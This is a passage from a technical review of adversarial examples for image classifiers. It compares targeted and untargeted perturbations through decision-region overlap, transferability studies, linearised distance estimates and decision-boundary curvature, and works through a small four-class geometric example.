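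An ensemble search looks for a point in the intersection of several target regions. This explains its advantage, since a point that four networks label as the target is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them. After a search on a single network, each match with a second network proves that the two target regions share a point. The matching rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of images for which the regions intersect within the allowed distance. A low rate does not prove that the regions barely overlap, because the search may have stopped outside the shared part.

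Later searches raised that lower bound considerably. Liu and colleagues found a matching rate of 1% on VGG-16 for perturbations made on ResNet-50. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.9% for the same source and a variant of VGG-16, using an established search that raises the target's logit directly. These perturbations were also smaller, changing no coordinate by more than 16 levels, compared with an average of 23 levels for Liu and colleagues. So the target regions of these two architectures often intersect near a photograph, and the 2017 searches missed the intersection.

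This also qualifies the conclusion of an older, large study, cited in the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), that targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. That result reflected the search methods of the time as much as the regions themselves.

### Changing the source network

If overlap governs targeted transfer, replacing the source network should change the matching rate even when the search stays the same. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* with several versions of ResNet-50, one trained naturally and the others trained adversarially against perturbations up to a chosen $L_2$ norm. They took 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and used each class once as a target.

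For convolutional networks, a very small amount of adversarial training worked best. With a training limit of 0.1, the rate rose from 43.6% to 73.1% on Inception v3, from 3.9% to 33.4% on the transformer ViT, and from 0.4% to 11.2% on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With a limit of 1, the rate on Inception v3 fell to 55.0%, while ViT and CLIP rose further, to 36.0% and 26.7%.

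Springer and colleagues explain the pattern through features, the numbers a network computes in the layer just before its logits. They perturbed one photograph until its features in the source network resembled those of a second photograph, then measured how similar the two images' features were in another network. For ViT, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 with a naturally trained source, about 0.21 with training limits of 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.09 with a limit of 5. They conclude that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks share, and suspect that very robust networks ignore some features that ordinary networks depend on.

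The rise and fall supports the overlap account. If stronger adversarial training only pushed perturbed images deeper into every network's target region, more of it should have kept helping. The support is indirect because the experiment compares features and does not measure the regions. All the source networks were ResNet-50s, so another architecture might peak at a different training limit or not peak at all.

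### Depth inside the target region

Another explanation concerns where in the source network's target region the search ends. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that a perturbed image transfers better from a flat place, where the loss for the target label stays low at all neighbouring points. If another network's boundary lies slightly elsewhere, an image in a flat place should still be on the correct side. Their search therefore minimises the highest loss found in a small box around the perturbed image:

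$$\min_r \; \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(x + r + n,\, t).$$

Here $n$ is an extra change of at most $\epsilon_n$ per coordinate, and $L(\cdot, t)$ is the loss for target label $t$. With cross-entropy, a loss below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) means that the target has a probability above one half and is therefore the network's label. If the highest loss in the box is below $\ln 2$, the whole box lies inside the target region.

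Qin and colleagues mostly used a box of 16 levels for targeted perturbations. When perturbations made on ResNet-50 were tested on Inception v3, adding their method to an established search raised the targeted success rate from 10.9% to 33.2%. On ViT-B/16, it raised the rate only from 0.4% to 1.7%, and their best combination of methods reached 7.4%. Larger boxes generally helped, with smaller gains near the top of the range they tested.

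The geometric part of the claim has less support than the success rates suggest. The flatness plots show untargeted perturbations on the source network, along random directions, so they do not establish that the targeted perturbations lie in flat regions or that those regions are flat for the receiving network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) states that the theoretical basis for the link between flatness and transfer remains underexplored.

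A later theoretical result helps explain the poor rates on ViT. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound on how badly a perturbed image can fail on new models. The bound depends on the image's success on the source models, the sharpness of the loss there, and how much the source models differ from the new ones. Depth inside ResNet-50's target region helps if the other network's region is slightly displaced, but does little if that region lies somewhere else entirely.

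### Spreading the target across the picture

Zeng and colleagues attribute many failures to networks relying on different parts of the picture to detect the target class. Their "regions" are areas of the photograph, such as its lower right corner, not class regions in image space. In one example, they perturbed a photograph to make VGG-16 classify it as a marmoset. Maps of the pixels that most affected each network's marmoset score highlighted different areas for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the perturbation failed on ResNet-50.

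Their remedy divides the picture into 16 blocks and requires the source network to classify both the whole picture and single blocks, with everything else blanked out, as the target. On average over 200 images, this raised the share of ResNet-50's highlighted area that VGG-16's highlighted area also covered from 0.38 to 0.65. Matching rates rose for every search they combined with the remedy.

Blanking most of a picture moves it much farther in image space than any step inside the box of Qin and colleagues, so the method looks for a perturbation that produces the target label at several widely separated points, one for each block. This is a different kind of depth from local flatness, and it suggests that target regions fail to overlap partly because each network needs evidence for the class in a particular place.

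The table compares the three approaches, with ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 16 levels per coordinate. DenseNet-121 is another convolutional network, and Swin is a vision transformer. Each cell gives the targeted success rate before and after the change.

| Study | Change | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Slightly robust source | 77.9% → 84.0% | 43.6% → 73.1% | ViT: 3.9% → 33.4% |
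| Qin and colleagues | Flat place | 74.9% → 88.5% | 10.9% → 33.2% | ViT-B/16: 0.4% → 1.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Target in many blocks | 70.0% → 78.5% | 9.1% → 22.3% | Swin: 13.4% → 28.8% |

The starting rates on Inception v3 range from 9.1% to 43.6% depending on the details of the set-up, so only rates within the same row can be safely compared. All three changes help, as the overlap account predicts, but in different ways. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) take another approach, which avoids relying on the source network's boundaries. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, they argue that information about class boundaries changes from one model to another, so they train a generator to make perturbed images resemble the target class as a whole. They report 32.63% targeted transfer from a version of VGG-19 to a WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet.

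### Transfer to vision transformers

The gap between targeted and untargeted transfer is widest when the two networks differ most. With a single source network and their strongest combination of methods, Qin and colleagues fooled Inception-ResNet-v2, a convolutional network, with 99.2% of untargeted perturbations and 70.4% of targeted ones. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the figures were 60.2% and 7.4%. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows that the two kinds of network also differ in slices, where the correct region of a ResNet appears as a small round patch and that of a vision transformer stretches along one axis.

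Untargeted rates on transformers are now much higher. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on 1,000 images with a limit of 16 levels per coordinate. One of the stronger gradient-based methods, with ResNet-50 as the source, fooled ViT in 46.3% of cases and Swin in 70.9%. The paper's standard settings allow 10 steps for an untargeted search and 300 for a targeted one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.5% over four vision transformers, also with ResNet-50 as the source. It apparently counts any wrong label as a success.

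Targeted rates are lower but no longer negligible. With a naturally trained ResNet-50 as the source, the strongest search that Zeng and colleagues tested reached the target label on Swin in 41.5% of cases. Adding their block method raised this to 54.2%, or 44.2% when the target was always the least likely class. The rate still depends heavily on the source. With Inception v3 instead of ResNet-50, the same search and block method reached only 11.4% on Swin for random targets. Combining the block method with a slightly robust ResNet-50 gave the highest rate on Swin, 60.2%. Each change raised the rate further when added to the other, so shared features and evidence in the right part of the picture seem to be partly separate conditions for the target regions to overlap.

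## Why one chosen class is harder to reach than any wrong class

An untargeted perturbation succeeds as soon as any wrong logit passes the logit of the correct class. A targeted perturbation must lift one particular logit above all the others, which on ImageNet means winning 999 comparisons at the same point. In symbols, let $y$ be the correct class and $t$ the target. The set $W$ of wrongly labelled points is a union, and the target region $R_t$ is an intersection:

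$$W = \bigcup_{j \neq y} \{z : f_j(z) > f_y(z)\}, \qquad R_t = \bigcap_{j \neq t} \{z : f_t(z) > f_j(z)\}.$$

Adding a class to the classifier adds a set to the union $W$, which can only grow, and a condition to the intersection $R_t$, which can only shrink. Only one of the 999 conditions compares the target with the correct class; the other 998 compare it with the remaining wrong classes.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the geometry for linear logits $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The region of the correct class is then a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and each face borders one wrong class. An untargeted perturbation only has to cross the nearest face, while a targeted perturbation has to reach the polyhedron of the chosen class, which may not share a face with the first one.

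### A small target region with straight edges

Four classes in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Put the image at the origin of a slice with coordinates $u$ and $v$, and let the logits be

$$f_y = 1, \qquad f_t = u, \qquad f_s = 2u - v - 0.8, \qquad f_r = u + v - 0.5.$$

At the origin the logits are 1, 0, −0.8 and −0.5, so the label is $y$. The nearest wrong class is $s$, although it has the lowest logit. Its boundary with $y$ is the line $2u - v = 1.8$, which is $1.8/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.805, from the image.

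The obvious way to reach $t$ is to move along the $u$ axis, the direction that raises $f_t$ fastest. On this axis $f_t$ equals $f_y$ at $u = 1$. But $f_s$ overtakes $f_y$ earlier, at $u = 0.9$, and rises twice as fast as $f_t$, so the label changes from $y$ to $s$ at 0.9 and stays $s$ for all larger $u$.

Class $t$ beats $y$ where $u > 1$, $s$ where $v > u - 0.8$ and $r$ where $v < 0.5$, so its region is the triangle with corners (1, 0.2), (1, 0.5) and (1.3, 0.5). The triangle's area is 0.045, or 0.36% of a disc of radius 2 around the image, while the three wrong classes together cover about 37% of that disc. The triangle lies in about 15 of the 360 degrees of directions from the image, but moving far enough reaches some wrong class in about 252 degrees.

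The nearest corner of the triangular target region is 1.02 from the image, so the shortest targeted perturbation in this slice is only 27% longer than the shortest untargeted one. But the region is tiny, and most directions miss it. All the boundaries here are straight, so a small, angular target region in a slice is not by itself evidence of curved boundaries.

The triangle is small because $t$ barely wins. The average of the other three logits is

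$$\frac{1 + (2u - v - 0.8) + (u + v - 0.5)}{3} = u - 0.1,$$

so $f_t$ exceeds this average by exactly 0.1 at every point of the slice. It can be the highest logit only where the other three are nearly equal. Lowering $f_t$ by 0.05 halves the sides of the triangle and leaves a quarter of its area. Lowering it by more than 0.1 removes $t$ from the slice altogether.

### Which classes extend to infinity in a slice

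The example follows a general rule for linear logits. In a slice, each logit is $f_k = a_k \cdot (u, v) + c_k$, where $a_k$ is the projection of the weight vector $w_k$ onto the plane and $c_k$ is a constant. Far out in a direction $e$, the constants hardly matter, and the label is the class with the largest $a_k \cdot e$.

If the vectors $a_k$ are plotted as points, their convex hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. The point farthest in a given direction is a corner of the hull, so a class has an unbounded region in the slice only if its projected weight vector is a corner. (The exception is a vector that happens to lie exactly on an edge between two corners, which can also produce an endless strip.) A class whose vector lies inside the hull has a bounded region or none. In the example, the vectors of $y$, $s$ and $r$ are (0, 0), (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the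 vector of $t$, (1, 0), is at the centroid of the triangle they form.

When there are many classes, few of them are corners. For $n$ points drawn at random from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a formula due to the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke puts the expected number of corners at about

$$2\sqrt{2\pi \ln n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives 13.2. The formula is a limit for large $n$, and the exact average is about 11.5 for 1,000 points and about 5.5 for 10 points. In this random model, more than half of 10 classes would therefore have an unbounded region in a typical slice, but only about 1% of 1,000 classes would.

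This calculation is an illustration, not a published explanation of any label count. Liu and colleagues found 9 to 21 labels per plane, which is in the same range, but the match may be a coincidence. Trained weight vectors are not random Gaussian points, network logits are not linear, and a picture has a finite extent. Classes inside the hull can also add bounded regions near the image.

The rule also depends on having only two dimensions. The full space of a 224×224 colour image has far more dimensions than classes, so 1,000 weight vectors would normally all be corners. Every class would then have an unbounded region, even if most regions were bounded or missing in a given slice.

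In the four-class example, suppose a third direction $q$, perpendicular to the slice, raises only the target logit, so $f_t = u + q$. In the parallel slice at $q = 1$, the triangle has sides of 3.3 instead of 0.3 and 121 times the area. In all three dimensions, the nearest point of the target region is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the image. This makes $t$ the nearest wrong class, which the original slice does not show.

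### Estimating distances from gradients

For linear logits, the distance from an image $x$ to the surface where classes $y$ and $t$ tie is

$$d_t = \frac{|f_y(x) - f_t(x)|}{\|\nabla (f_y - f_t)(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is the rate at which a step in the best direction closes that gap. For a neural network, the same formula with the gradients at $x$ gives a linearised distance, which is exact only if the logits stay linear between $x$ and the boundary. The table applies the formula to the four-class example, in the original slice.

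| Class | Logit at the image | Gap to $y$ | Rate of closing | Linearised distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.020 |
| $r$ | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.414 | 1.061 | 1.061 |
| $s$ | −0.8 | 1.8 | 2.236 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Class $t$ has the highest logit and class $s$ the lowest, but $s$ is the nearest class because its logit gap, though the widest, closes fastest.

Only the linearised distance to $t$ is too short. The perpendicular from the image meets the tie between $y$ and $t$ at (1, 0), where $f_y$ and $f_t$ are both 1 but $f_s$ is 1.2. In general, the linearised distance to a class is too short when a third class has a higher logit at the point where the perpendicular meets the tie. The error has no upper limit. If $f_t$ were 0.15 lower, the formula would give a distance of 1.15, even though $t$ would have no region in the slice.

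This problem cannot arise for the nearest wrong class of a linear classifier. If a third class scored higher at the point where the nearest wrong class ties with $y$, the third class's boundary with $y$ would be even nearer. The formula therefore gives the exact length of the shortest untargeted perturbation, but only a lower bound for most chosen targets.

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searches for small untargeted perturbations. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the approximation's nearest decision boundary, and repeats with new gradients until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image vector's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method with its step size set so that 90% of images changed label. According to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool took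 fewer than four steps in most cases, so a linear approximation works well over these short distances.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that, even without a chosen target, DeepFool often overshoots the boundary and its perturbations generally do not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must. Their method adds a step that corrects the angle, and it reduced the median $L_2$ norm of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10.

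*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out that DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen class. To reach a chosen class $t$, an attack needs some way to lower the scores of third classes as well as the score of $y$. If DeepFool were modified only to step towards the tie between $y$ and $t$ every time, regardless of which face is nearest, it would reach (1, 0) in the four-class example, where the label is $s$.

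*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) made an early attempt to estimate how hard a particular target class would be to reach. It defines an "adversarial distance" as 1 minus the share of input coordinates that have a positive score in a map computed for the target class, so a value near 1 predicts a difficult target. It can rank targets for an image, but it does not measure how far the image is from the target region.

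### Choosing targets by linearised distance

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use the linearised distance to choose which classes to target. AutoAttack, the collection of attacks used by the main robustness benchmark, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT instead calculates the linearised distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and targets the nine with the smallest distance. For two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Like class $s$ in the example, these classes had low logits but were not far away.

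For five ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, MALT lowered the share of images that withstood attack by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points compared with AutoAttack, or one to three images in a test set of 5,000. More persuasively, attacking nine targets chosen by linearised distance broke every image that the full AutoAttack broke, in about a fifth of the time. Melamed and colleagues also tried scoring all 1,000 classes instead of 100 on one network, and the result did not change.

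They also tested how far linearity holds by measuring how much the gradient changes on the way from an image to a point at the edge of the permitted range. The relative change was

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x + r)\|}{\|\nabla N(x)\|},$$

where $N$ stands for the network's output and $r$ for the step. For random steps $\alpha$ was very small. For steps along the gradient it was larger, because small deviations added up. Its average was nearly the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32×32 images in 100 classes, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues also prove near-linearity for two-layer networks whose training images lie in a flat subspace, but only for steps perpendicular to that subspace.

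The logits changed less linearly for the photograph that needed the 52nd class. Melamed and colleagues suspect that the network is less linear near images that are hard to attack. If so, linearised distances are least reliable for the most distant targets. All the networks in these tests were hardened against attack, so the results may not apply to naturally trained ones.

Their score comes from the formula for $L_2$ length, but their experiments limited the $L_\infty$ norm. For $L_\infty$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of by the gradient's $L_2$ length. The score's success therefore shows that it ranks targets usefully, but is only weak evidence that the distances are accurate.

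### How much farther away is a chosen class?

In Carlini and Wagner's results for Inception v3, the average distance from an image to a random target class is three times the average distance to the nearest wrong class. The average distance to the least likely class is seven times that to the nearest wrong class.

These ratios reflect more than the effect of third classes. Even if every wrong class had a whole half-space to itself, a random one would be farther away than the nearest of 999. To isolate the effect of third classes, one would have to compare the distance to each target region with the distance to the tie between that target and the correct class. In the four-class example, third classes account for very little of the difference. Ignoring them, $t$ is 1 away and $s$ is 0.805 away, and the third class adds only 0.02.

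Such comparisons also depend on how the easiest and hardest targets are defined. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest case needs no change for the other 20% of images. Including those images lowers the average change needed for the easiest target. Sampling 100 of the 999 wrong classes raises that average, because the sample usually misses the nearest class. It usually misses the farthest class too, so the range between the easiest and hardest targets looks narrower than it is.

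*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) compares targeted and untargeted perturbations on six networks, using searches that rely only on the label the network gives each submitted image. It uses 1,000 images per network for untargeted perturbations and 1,000 pairs of images for targeted ones, with the second image in each pair supplying the target class. The CGBA search is designed for gently curved boundaries, and its variant CGBA-H for sharply curved ones. The table gives the lower of the two searches' median $L_2$ norms after 20,000 submitted images. PreActResNet-18 is a version of ResNet, and WRN-40 is a wider one.

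| Dataset | Network | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 4.03 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 4.52 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.78 | 4.83 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.135 | 0.247 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 2.0 |

All these values are upper bounds, and the targeted ones on ImageNet are probably the loosest. As the number of submitted images rose from 15,000 to 20,000, the targeted median for ResNet-50 fell by 28%, from 5.63 to 4.03, while the untargeted median fell by 13%. Neither search had converged, and the targeted one was further from converging. The ImageNet searches were also restricted to low-frequency perturbations, which span a sixteenth of the dimensions of the full space. The ratio of 6.8 therefore probably exaggerates how much farther away the target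 regions are. Carlini and Wagner's ratio of three, from a search that used gradients, is likely to be closer to the true value.

On CIFAR-10 the searches covered the full space and had nearly stopped improving, so the ratio of about two is more trustworthy. A smaller ratio would be expected with 10 classes, because the nearest of nine wrong classes is usually not as unusually close as the nearest of 999, and fewer other classes compete with the target. Reza and colleagues also attribute the wider target regions on CIFAR-10 to its smaller number of classes. But the two datasets also differ in image size and networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

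### Curved boundaries or corners

Reza and colleagues also traced the boundary in planes around ten starting images. Each plane contained the image, a point on the boundary and the estimated normal at that point. The boundary bent gently for five images with no chosen target, but sharply around a narrow region for five pairs with a target class. They describe this as a difference in curvature, roughly how quickly a surface turns.

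Ten traces from the first step of a search are limited evidence, and the boundary points were not close to the images. The targeted search starts by moving towards another photograph and reaches the target region at an $L_2$ distance of about 85. The part of the target region nearest to the image may therefore look quite different from the narrow regions in the traces.

Corners could also produce the same contrast without any curvature. In the four-class example, the edge of the correct region turns by 27 and 45 degrees at its two corners, while the edge of the target region turns by 90, 135 and 135 degrees at its three. A coarse trace of these straight lines would show a gently bent untargeted boundary and a sharply bent targeted one. The nearly straight boundaries in Fawzi and colleagues' slices also had corners of this kind.

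The distinction matters for attacks that treat the boundary as flat. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, do this for untargeted perturbations, relying on earlier findings that boundaries near images have low curvature. They prove that, with unlimited queries, their search converges on the shortest $L_2$ perturbation if

$$\kappa \rho < 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the boundary and $1/\kappa$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against it. In other words, the boundary must bend less sharply than a sphere centred on the image that just touches it. The proof does not cover chosen targets. A search along the normal may miss a narrow target region completely, as Reza and colleagues warn, and in the four-class example it does, because the normal to the tie between $y$ and $t$ leads into the region of $s$.

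Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured the bending by fitting circles to the boundary in planes like those of Reza and colleagues. The curvature is the distance from the image to the current boundary point, divided by the radius of the circle. Its logarithm is 0 when the distance and radius are equal, and positive when the radius is smaller, which means the boundary bends more sharply. The table shows the average logarithms for the nearest and farthest ranges of distance, from 50 pairs of images.

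| Dataset | $L_2$ distance | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0–1 | −1.66 | −2.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3–4 | 1.17 | −0.82 |
| ImageNet | 0–10 | 2.23 | −0.67 |
| ImageNet | 30–40 | 3.24 | −0.89 |

Sun does not give the base of the logarithm. It cannot be 10, because he discarded curvatures above 1,000, which would limit the averages to 3, and some of his are higher. If it is the natural logarithm, the radius of curvature for ImageNet targets in the nearest range is typically about a ninth of the distance to the boundary, compared with about twice the distance when there is no target. On CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted boundaries both bend only gently close to the image.

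This measure of curvature depends on the distance from the image, which complicates comparisons between distances. If a search halves its distance from the image while the boundary keeps the same radius, the measure also halves. Reza and colleagues say that the boundary becomes flatter relative to the image as the search gets closer, which can be true even if the surface bends no less. On ImageNet, the targeted curvature falls by a factor of less than three between the farthest distance range and the nearest, while the midpoint of the distance range falls by a factor of seven. The radius of the circles therefore seems to shrink towards the image, so in ordinary units of length the targeted boundary bends more sharply there.

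The measurements also depend on the plane. Within the planes, the estimated normal was typically off by 38 to 48 degrees. Using more queries to estimate the normal reduced the average logarithm on CIFAR-10 from 1.79 to 1.49. The contrast between targeted and untargeted boundaries on ImageNet is much larger than this reduction, so errors of this size are unlikely to explain it.

Corners could still account for part of the measured curvature. Sun defines the targeted boundary as the surface where the logits of the correct class and the target are equal, but his search only checks whether the label is the target, so it also includes the target's boundaries with third classes. A circle through a right-angled corner and two points at a distance $h$ on either side has a radius of $h/\sqrt{2}$, so the measured curvature grows without limit as the points move closer together. On a smooth surface,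 it would approach a fixed value. Discarding curvatures above 1,000 removes some of the most extreme corners, but not those where the sampled points are farther apart.

The number of classes is at most part of the explanation. For targets at distances of 30 to 40, the average logarithm was between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, compared with 3.24 for the naturally trained network, although all four networks have 1,000 classes. Adversarial training may have made the surfaces smoother, or it may have moved the third classes so that they cut into the target region less sharply.

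Recording the label just outside the target region would help show whether a bend in its boundary is a curve in one surface or a corner where two surfaces meet. If the region borders the correct class all the way around the bend, the surface between those two classes must be curved. If the neighbouring label changes from the correct class to a third class at the bend, the bend is at least partly a corner. The searches already receive these labels, so the test would need few extra queries.

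## Distance and curvature of the boundary around an image

Fitting a circle to a traced boundary does not distinguish a curve from a corner. Principal curvatures avoid this problem because they describe a single point on one surface, where two particular logits are equal. They are also related to distance, since a boundary far from an image cannot curve tightly around it. Researchers have measured principal curvatures mostly near untargeted perturbations of 32×32 images, so the results are only indirect evidence about target regions.

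### Principal curvatures

Let $x$ be an image whose correct class is $i$, and let $z$ be a point where the logit $f_i$ equals the logit $f_j$ of a wrong class $j$. With $F = f_i - f_j$ as before, $F(z) = 0$ and $F(x) > 0$. The gradient $\nabla F(z)$ points towards the side where $f_i > f_j$, and the directions perpendicular to it form the tangent plane, which has $d - 1$ dimensions.

Starting from $z$, move a short distance $t$ along a tangent direction $v$ of length 1, then a distance $s$ along the gradient, towards the image's side. To second order, $F$ changes by

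$$s\,\|\nabla F\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\, v^\top H v,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of $F$. The new point is still on the surface if this change is zero, which gives

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa(v)\,t^2, \qquad \kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

A circle of radius $R$ departs from its tangent line by about $t^2/2R$, so the size of $\kappa(v)$ is 1 divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle. The curvature is positive if the surface bends towards the image on both sides of $z$, and negative if it bends away. For example, $F = 4 - u^2 - w^2$ is zero on a circle of radius 2 around an image at the origin. At the point (2, 0) the gradient has length 4 and $v^\top H v = -2$, so $\kappa = 0.5$, which is 1 divided by the radius.

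Restricting $-H/\|\nabla F\|$ to the tangent plane gives a symmetric matrix with $d - 1$ eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and the eigenvectors are the principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. Each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures for CIFAR-10 images and 150,527 for 224×224 colour images.

Along any other tangent direction, the curvature is a weighted average of the principal curvatures. Its average over random tangent directions is their plain mean. If one principal curvature is 5 and the other 3,070 are zero, the curvature along a random tangent direction is typically about 0.002, and the boundary looks straight. This is why slices near one image can look so different. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce four slices of one network near the same image. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, flat in a third, and very far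 away in the fourth, which uses random directions.

### A limit at the nearest point

Suppose that $z$ is the nearest boundary point to $x$, at distance $\rho$. A point of the surface reached by moving $t$ along a tangent direction then has a squared distance from the image of

$$t^2 + \left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2\right)^2 = \rho^2 + (1 - \kappa\rho)\,t^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\kappa^2 t^4.$$

If $\kappa\rho$ were greater than 1, the term in $t^2$ would be negative, and points close to $z$ would be nearer to the image than $z$ itself. This is impossible, so

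$$\kappa \le \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

At the boundary point nearest the image, no principal curvature can exceed one divided by the distance to the image. The limit is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.25 at a distance of 0.8. A boundary at this limit curves like a sphere centred on the image. Negative curvature has no such limit. The same bound holds at the nearest point of a target region, unless that point is a corner.

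The sign of the curvature matters most for perturbations that are slightly off the shortest direction. At an angle of 30 degrees to it, a flat boundary is $1.15\rho$ away, and a boundary that curls around the image with radius $\rho$ is $\rho$ away. A boundary that bends away with the same radius is $1.73\rho$ away, and perturbations at any larger angle never reach it.

A perturbation parallel to the tangent plane never reaches a flat boundary, but it reaches a boundary with curvature $\kappa > 0$ at a distance of about $\sqrt{2\rho/\kappa}$, where $\rho$ is the shortest distance to the boundary. For $\rho = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 5$, that is 0.2, twice the shortest distance. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) use this effect to explain how adding the same perturbation to many different images can change most of their labels. They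 prove that such a perturbation exists if the boundaries near most images bend towards those images along the same directions, and they report that deep networks meet this condition.

### Curvature in networks with flat boundary pieces

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, explain that this divides the input space into a huge number of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, and that within each polytope every logit is a linear function of the image.

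The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and it bends only at the creases. The Hessian is zero inside every piece and does not exist at a crease, so the formula gives zero curvature wherever it applies. Similarly, a regular polygon with 100 sides has straight sides but turns by 3.6 degrees at each corner, so it closely follows a circle. Creases differ from the corners of a target region because the same two classes meet on both sides of a crease.

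A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its curvature can be measured only over a chosen distance, as the amount the gradient turns along a short step divided by the step's length. A step within one piece gives zero, and a very long step may include bends that have little to do with the original point. Croce and colleagues found that the solution of their search within a polytope touches many of its faces at once, which suggests that many pieces meet near the points of interest.

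The flat pieces also allow an exact calculation in principle. Within one polytope, finding the nearest tie with a given wrong class is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. For a chosen target, the problem has one condition for each rival class, so it accounts for third classes correctly. Solving it in every polytope would give the exact distance to the target region, but there are far too many polytopes to do this. Croce and colleagues check 400 or 500 per image, so their distances are also upper bounds.

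### Mostly flat, with a few strong bends

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN (Network in Network), at the nearest boundary point they could find for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary is nearly flat in most directions. The rest included strong curvatures of both signs, with more weight on the negative side, which means the boundary bends away from the image more than towards it.

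"Large majority" is not an exact count, and no natural threshold separates flat directions from curved ones. Fawzi and colleagues looked for curved directions that many images share. They combined the most strongly curved directions at 100 training images into a common set, then measured the curvature along these directions near new images. The boundary was again much more curved along the leading directions than along random ones. Displayed as images, the leading directions look like small striped patches.

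The first 200 shared directions span 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions. Random noise should have about $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or 0.25, of its length in this subspace, and the measured value matched this. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length there for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN. Noise confined to the subspace also changed many more labels than noise perpendicular to it.

This overlap must come from directions in which the boundary bends near other images, because the shortest perturbation of an image is perpendicular to the boundary and therefore to every principal direction at that point. Plausibly, the boundary's normal varies from place to place mainly within one small set of directions, which are both the directions of attack and the directions in which the boundary bends.

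Fawzi and colleagues used the negative bias in curvature to detect perturbed images. Pushing an image just across a boundary puts it on the other side of the same surface, which reverses the sign of the average curvature. Using this sign, they correctly identified 97% of original and 96% of perturbed images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. For ImageNet, they estimated the curvature at the image itself and averaged it over all wrong classes. This version was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet with the best threshold, but its accuracy fell as the perturbations grew.

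The 2017 paper uses signs inconsistently. Its table of detection rates has headings opposite to the text, and its printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for its definition of $F$. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), notes in a footnote that the sign depends on the position of the image, and illustrates this with a drawing. It also reports the negative bias across networks and on ImageNet.

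A negative average curvature is compatible with the proof by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which requires shared positive curvature only in a small subspace. The boundary can still bend away from the image in more directions than towards it.

### Distances along 50 perpendicular directions

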